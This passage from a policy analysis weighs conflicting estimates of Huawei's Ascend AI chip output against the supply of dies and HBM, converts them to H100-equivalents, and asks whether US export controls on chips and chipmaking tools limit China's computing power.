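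Stockpiled dies could explain much more of the disagreement. SemiAnalysis counts shipped chips, regardless of who made the dies. Kessler's term, "production capacity", more naturally means what Huawei's factories and suppliers can make, which would exclude dies that TSMC had already delivered. JP Morgan's 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies would be enough for 300,000 to 325,000 910Cs. Packaging losses of 25 percent would reduce that to 225,000 to 245,000, which is close to Kessler's limit. His quoted sentence doesn't make clear whether he excluded the TSMC dies, but if he did, he and SemiAnalysis could both be roughly right about the chips they were counting.

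Patel and colleagues would still disagree with Kessler about SMIC, which they think made enough dies on its own in 2025 for about seven times Kessler's limit. They argue that SMIC could soon produce more than a million dies a year with less than 10 percent of its advanced capacity. At CSIS's figure of 16 good dies per wafer, a million dies a year would take about 5,200 wafers a month. That is 9 percent of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2026, but more than a quarter of the 20,000 that Nikkei reports for the whole of China. The remaining dispute is therefore about factory capacity rather than stockpiles.

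The figure of 200,000 was probably much too low as a count of the chips Huawei would ship in 2025. Mizuho expected more than 700,000, according to Wccftech, although that count included the old 910A. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, relying partly on SemiAnalysis's data. Epoch AI also cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and Korean HBM inside the 910C, which is consistent with foreign parts explaining much of the gap between 200,000 and the higher figures.

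Even specialists who agree about policy have used very different numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption and called it double the highest public estimates, though Patel and colleagues had already published a slightly higher estimate. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who doubts that Huawei can catch Nvidia, described the uncertainty between 200,000 and "millions" as legitimate in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

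### The White House, Nvidia and the interests behind the counts

The "millions" figure came partly from the US government. By the time President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, White House officials reportedly thought Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, at least ten times Kessler's upper limit for 2025. Two million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks of HBM, which is more than China's stockpile and eight times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in 2026. The claim is plausible for processor dies, since Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could support over 5 million 910Cs if memory were plentiful. But as a forecast of finished chips, it doesn't account for the limited supply of memory.

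A high number suited the White House at that moment because it strengthened the case for selling the H200. If Huawei looks stronger, an export ban seems to achieve less and it is easier to argue for licences. Nvidia, which has made its own submission to the government about Huawei's output, also has a commercial interest in a high number.

Kessler had mixed incentives. He runs the controls, and a low count suggests that they work. But he was testifying at a budget hearing, and in the same testimony he warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. In his prepared statement to the full committee in July 2026, he asked for enforcement funding to rise from $122 million to $301 million and gave no new figure for Huawei. SemiAnalysis sells research on the industry, and Patel and colleagues used their article to call for tighter limits on HBM and on CXMT. Their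 die count makes Huawei look strong, while their memory count makes the controls look effective, so their figures don't fully support either side of the policy argument.

### Whether the stockpiles ran out in 2026

No published inventory shows whether the die bank or the HBM is gone. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI says that Huawei used much of its stock for 2025 production and assumes that it will use the rest in 2026. That assumption can't confirm the earlier forecasts, but the analysis does suggest that the HBM lasted somewhat longer than Patel and colleagues expected. The 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 use the 280,000 chips' worth of HBM left from 2024 and the 150,000 chips' worth that smuggling saved.

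Both stocks were also becoming less useful, because what remained could only go into more 910Cs. Huawei can't build the newer Ascend 950, which has smaller dies, from TSMC's old 910B dies. The stockpiled memory, mostly HBM2E in 16-gigabyte stacks, doesn't fit the 950DT.

Epoch AI's total for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, or 990,000 without the chips that need stockpiled or smuggled memory. The lower figure is a better guide to what Huawei can keep making. In 2025 almost every Ascend needed foreign HBM, so the output Huawei could sustain grew from very little to almost a million chips in a year. Three quarters of the 990,000 are 950PRs, which use the slower memory.

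The Institute for Progress is less optimistic about Huawei. In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited its estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. Epoch AI rates the B300 at 6.75 times an Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. If the institute used the same measure, its range is equivalent to about 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.07 million 950-series chips is near the top of that range, before counting any 910Cs.

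## From chip counts to export controls and future Chinese compute

Even an agreed count of Ascends would not settle whether the United States should keep its export controls. Wildeford states in his headline that Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating the controls, and in his subtitle that loosening them would surrender an American advantage. The second claim follows from the first only if Chinese developers want more computing power than Chinese factories can supply, the controls on tools and memory help hold that supply down, and American chips, if sold, would add to the computing power China has rather than just take customers from Huawei. The headline and subtitle don't include these steps, so the evidence on them comes from other people.

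### Ginn, Nvidia and the eight H20s

Aaron Ginn, a co-founder of the AI company Hydra Host, published an op-ed in *The Wall Street Journal* on the day of Wildeford's post. His example was GLM-4.5, an open model that Z.ai had released the week before. Telecom Live's *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* reproduces the op-ed's opening, where Ginn wrote that GLM-4.5 cost 13 percent as much as DeepSeek's model, met Western standards in coding and reasoning, and ran on only eight Nvidia H20s. He took this as proof that restricting chip exports "isn't working".

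Eight chips are enough to run one copy of the model, but we can't infer from that how many Z.ai needed to train it or would need to serve millions of users. The H20 is an American chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China until April 2025, so a model that runs on it is poor evidence that China can do without American chips. If anything, the example shows that H20s are useful to Chinese developers, as supporters of a ban believe.

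Nvidia endorsed the op-ed and said on X that the H20 controls "didn't slow China" and had only stifled American leadership, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*. But the H20 ban was less than four months old when Z.ai released GLM-4.5, and Chinese companies still had the H20s they had bought before the ban, so the release could not show whether the ban slowed anyone down.

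Nvidia also argued to the US government that the controls help Huawei. The Wire China reviewed a report in which Nvidia said Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia warned that Huawei's production would soar if Nvidia stayed out of China, but it gave no timeframe and did not mention the difference in performance between the two companies' chips.

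Ginn made a similar argument in RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (October 2025). He wrote that SMIC was growing from 45,000 advanced wafers a month to 80,000 by 2027, enough for "millions of accelerators a year". The wafer figures are SemiAnalysis's, but SemiAnalysis expected scarce memory to hold Huawei far below that output in 2026. Ginn thought CXMT had stockpiled enough older Japanese tools to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in time for the next Ascends. CXMT does seem to have managed that, but Epoch AI estimates that there will be enough Chinese HBM for only 240,000 chips in 2026.

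### Whether China is short of computing power

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". AI Frontiers quotes him and adds that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. Limiting a paid service costs a company money, so the restriction is better evidence of a shortage than Liang's statement. In a December 2025 technical paper, DeepSeek again named computing power as its biggest constraint, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

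AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused. It partly attributes this to state-owned companies managing their data centres badly, and suggests, on what it calls weak evidence, that the controls led some of them to buy chips for political reasons. DeepSeek can't use chips that sit idle in those data centres, so China can have both unused chips and a shortage. But then some of the shortage comes from how China distributes its chips, and making more of them would not fix that part.

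Beijing's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a desperate shortage. On 22 April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China, because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* traces this to a January 2026 directive to block imports of the chip, when officials told companies not to buy it unless necessary. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations had argued that China's refusal of the much weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, and China refused those too. A simpler explanation is that Beijing will accept a shortage for some time to keep customers for Huawei.

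### Whether the controls caused the shortage

A low count of Chinese chips could result from export controls or from SMIC being bad at making them. Attributing it to the controls requires an estimate of what SMIC would have produced without them.

AI Frontiers starts its version of that history in 2018, when the United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV lithography machines from SMIC. Without that pressure, SMIC would have received its first machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. Beijing would then have increased its investment, and SMIC would likely have overtaken Samsung and Intel to become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Western companies would have invested less because they would have expected SMIC to drive down prices, as Chinese factories have done with older types of chips. CXMT would also have had a better route to modern HBM.

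The Dutch government did block a specific sale of EUV equipment to SMIC, but what SMIC would have achieved with it is conjecture. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines and still trail TSMC, so SMIC might have had trouble with yield anyway. However, SMIC would have needed fewer exposures for each layer, and CSIS's sources blamed missing American tools for its low output, so it is hard to believe that the restrictions made no difference.

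This is mainly an argument for controls on chipmaking tools. The debate in August 2025 was about loosening controls on finished chips, and Washington could allow H20 sales to China while still keeping lithography machines from SMIC. Wildeford's subtitle is right only if the chip controls work too. AI Frontiers finds that the tool restrictions significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking, but that the chip restrictions had "not seriously slowed" improvements in Chinese models as of July 2025.

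### Self-sufficiency and efficient models

Critics also argue that the controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. Before the restrictions, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and Chinese developers wrote software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that the controls protected Huawei from foreign competition and brought it customers, and that Huawei used the opportunity to expand its research and production.

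Eye on China reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025. This increase makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, because the share can rise without any new production. A country that makes 10 chips and imports 90 is 10 percent self-sufficient. If it cuts imports to 15, it becomes 40 percent self-sufficient, with a quarter of the chips it had before. The critics still have a case, because China's production has grown a lot.

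The controls may help Huawei most in software. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which the controls push more work onto Ascend chips, developers run into faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei fixes them and learns what its next chip has to support for new models. Nvidia built much of its lead this way. Epoch AI calls Huawei's loop "nascent" and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

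Defenders of the controls reply that China would pursue self-sufficiency regardless. Gregory Allen pointed out on a CSIS podcast that in 2020, before Washington restricted Nvidia's exports, Beijing gave its industry three years to eliminate non-Chinese technology. But the United States had already blocked SMIC's EUV purchase by then, which weakens his point. Allen also argued in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025) that without the controls, Huawei would be a "much more significant threat to Nvidia" today. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues more convincingly that a pause in the controls would not persuade China to stop subsidising its own chipmakers, because China knows that Washington could cut it off again at any time.

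I find the reply convincing about subsidies, less so about customers.

Beijing decides what to subsidise, but companies such as Alibaba choose chips largely on performance. With H200s in its data centres, Alibaba would have less reason to rewrite its software for Ascend. However, Beijing's block on the H200 pushes companies towards Ascend regardless of US export policy.

Critics also argue that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, thanks to better memory management and synthetic data. However, efficient methods also help developers with more chips. DeepSeek releases its models openly, so American labs can study them and apply the same ideas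 on much larger machines.

### Turning Ascends into H100-equivalents

If Huawei makes 300,000 910Cs and each has 60 percent of an H100's performance, the total is 180,000 H100-equivalents. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the 60 percent figure to DeepSeek's researchers. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai's free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon* describes it as a figure for inference, the running of finished models. At the chips' advertised speeds, the total would be 243,000 H100-equivalents.

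Epoch AI uses advertised speed, in a measure called total processing power (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on:

- H100: 990 × 16 = 15,840
- Ascend 910C: 800 × 16 = 12,800, or 0.81 of an H100
- Ascend 950: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, or 0.51 of an H100

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on keeps it from looking faster just because those numbers are shorter. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, far above Epoch AI's rating. The number format probably explains the difference, since the 950PR performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which is about the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit mode to compare.

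Applying these ratios to Epoch AI's chip counts for 2026 gives about 890,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 880,000 that Epoch publishes. The 430,000 910Cs contribute about 350,000 and the 1.07 million 950s about 540,000. Using DeepSeek's figure of 60 percent for the 910Cs would lower the total to about 800,000.

### Forecasts of Huawei's share

The Council on Foreign Relations published its forecast in December 2025, and Epoch AI's followed in 2026. Both measure Huawei against Nvidia.

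| Forecast | Year | Huawei chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, generous case | 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| Same | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| Same | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 240,000 | about 0.5% |
| Same | 2028 | not stated | about 1% |

Huawei's projected share for 2026 is small whichever inputs one uses, and the two forecasts agree more closely on that share than on the inputs. The Council's two million chips, half 910Cs and half 950s, come to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly 50 percent more than Epoch AI's total. But a 4 percent share implies that Nvidia makes about 33 million, while Epoch AI expects 23 million. Dividing the Council's Huawei figure by Epoch AI's Nvidia figure gives 5.7 percent, just below Epoch AI's upper extreme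 of 6 percent.

In the Council's generous case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, yet its share falls by more than half because Nvidia's chips improve faster. The Council expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by late 2027. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total computing power gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, the memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but the advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. So even if CXMT solves its memory production problems, Huawei's chips will still be much weaker than Nvidia's.

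The 1 percent forecast excludes the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM, so the forecast understates what Huawei could make from Chinese parts. Adding the 750,000 950PRs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 raises Huawei's output using Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further chips of this kind, though Huawei could change them if HBM stays scarce. Huawei also does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth. With Chinese HBM only, Epoch AI puts that output at 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

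Epoch AI modelled two scenarios that favour Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. If China's memory industry expanded very quickly through 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

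None of these percentages compares China with the United States, because Nvidia sells worldwide and both countries have AI chip designers besides Nvidia and Huawei. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

### Chinese models in 2026

In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 85.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 84.0 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.0. Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the company says it trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Ascend 910Bs, with no Nvidia chips at any stage. Also in June 2026, the food delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on about 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz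 China concluded that the export controls "may no longer prevent the training of state-of-the-art Chinese foundation models".

A 910B has half the processing power of a 910C, so Z.ai's 100,000 chips come to about 40,000 H100-equivalents on paper. That is less than 5 percent of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A company can therefore train a competitive model on a very small part of Huawei's output, even if the total falls far short of Nvidia's. Wildeford's headline has held up poorly if defeating the export controls means training such a model without Nvidia chips, but much better if it means replacing the American chips that China can't buy.

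Z.ai's choice of chip is also a reason for caution about Chinese self-sufficiency. Huawei shipped most of its 910Bs while it still relied on TSMC's dies and foreign memory, so Z.ai may have trained its models on parts that Huawei can no longer get. A developer also needs chips for much more than one successful training run, including experiments beforehand and serving users afterwards. AI Frontiers thinks the controls may have hurt Chinese companies most in serving users. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia.

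### Imports, smuggling and rented computing

Chinese developers can use more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, partly because of those Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. It uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's share would be about 2.5 million. Most of that comes from Chinese companies' chips and rented cloud computing, but legal imports and smuggled chips also contribute.

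Legal imports could grow quickly if both governments allowed it. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in any single year before 2028 or 2029. Adamson, Khan and colleagues, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, estimate that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than 4 times as much if Nvidia could sell the B30A. In their most aggressive scenario, China gains slightly more than the United States.

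Those sales would be very large, since the January 2026 rule would allow only about 900,000 H200s. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so this number roughly equals the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei. The Institute for Progress gets a higher ratio, four to one, because it expects China to make far fewer chips. Depending on the disputed count of Ascends, American sales would double China's new supply or multiply it by five, but as of Lutnick's statement in April they had added nothing.

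Smuggling is harder to measure. AI Frontiers says that the United States has enforced its export controls much less effectively than most observers expected, but that smugglers probably could not easily keep moving millions of chips.

The export controls allow Chinese companies to rent American chips through the cloud, so they don't need to smuggle chips to train on Nvidia hardware they aren't allowed to buy. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's AI computing power. Washington could cut off access to rented chips, which it can't do with Ascends or smuggled H200s.
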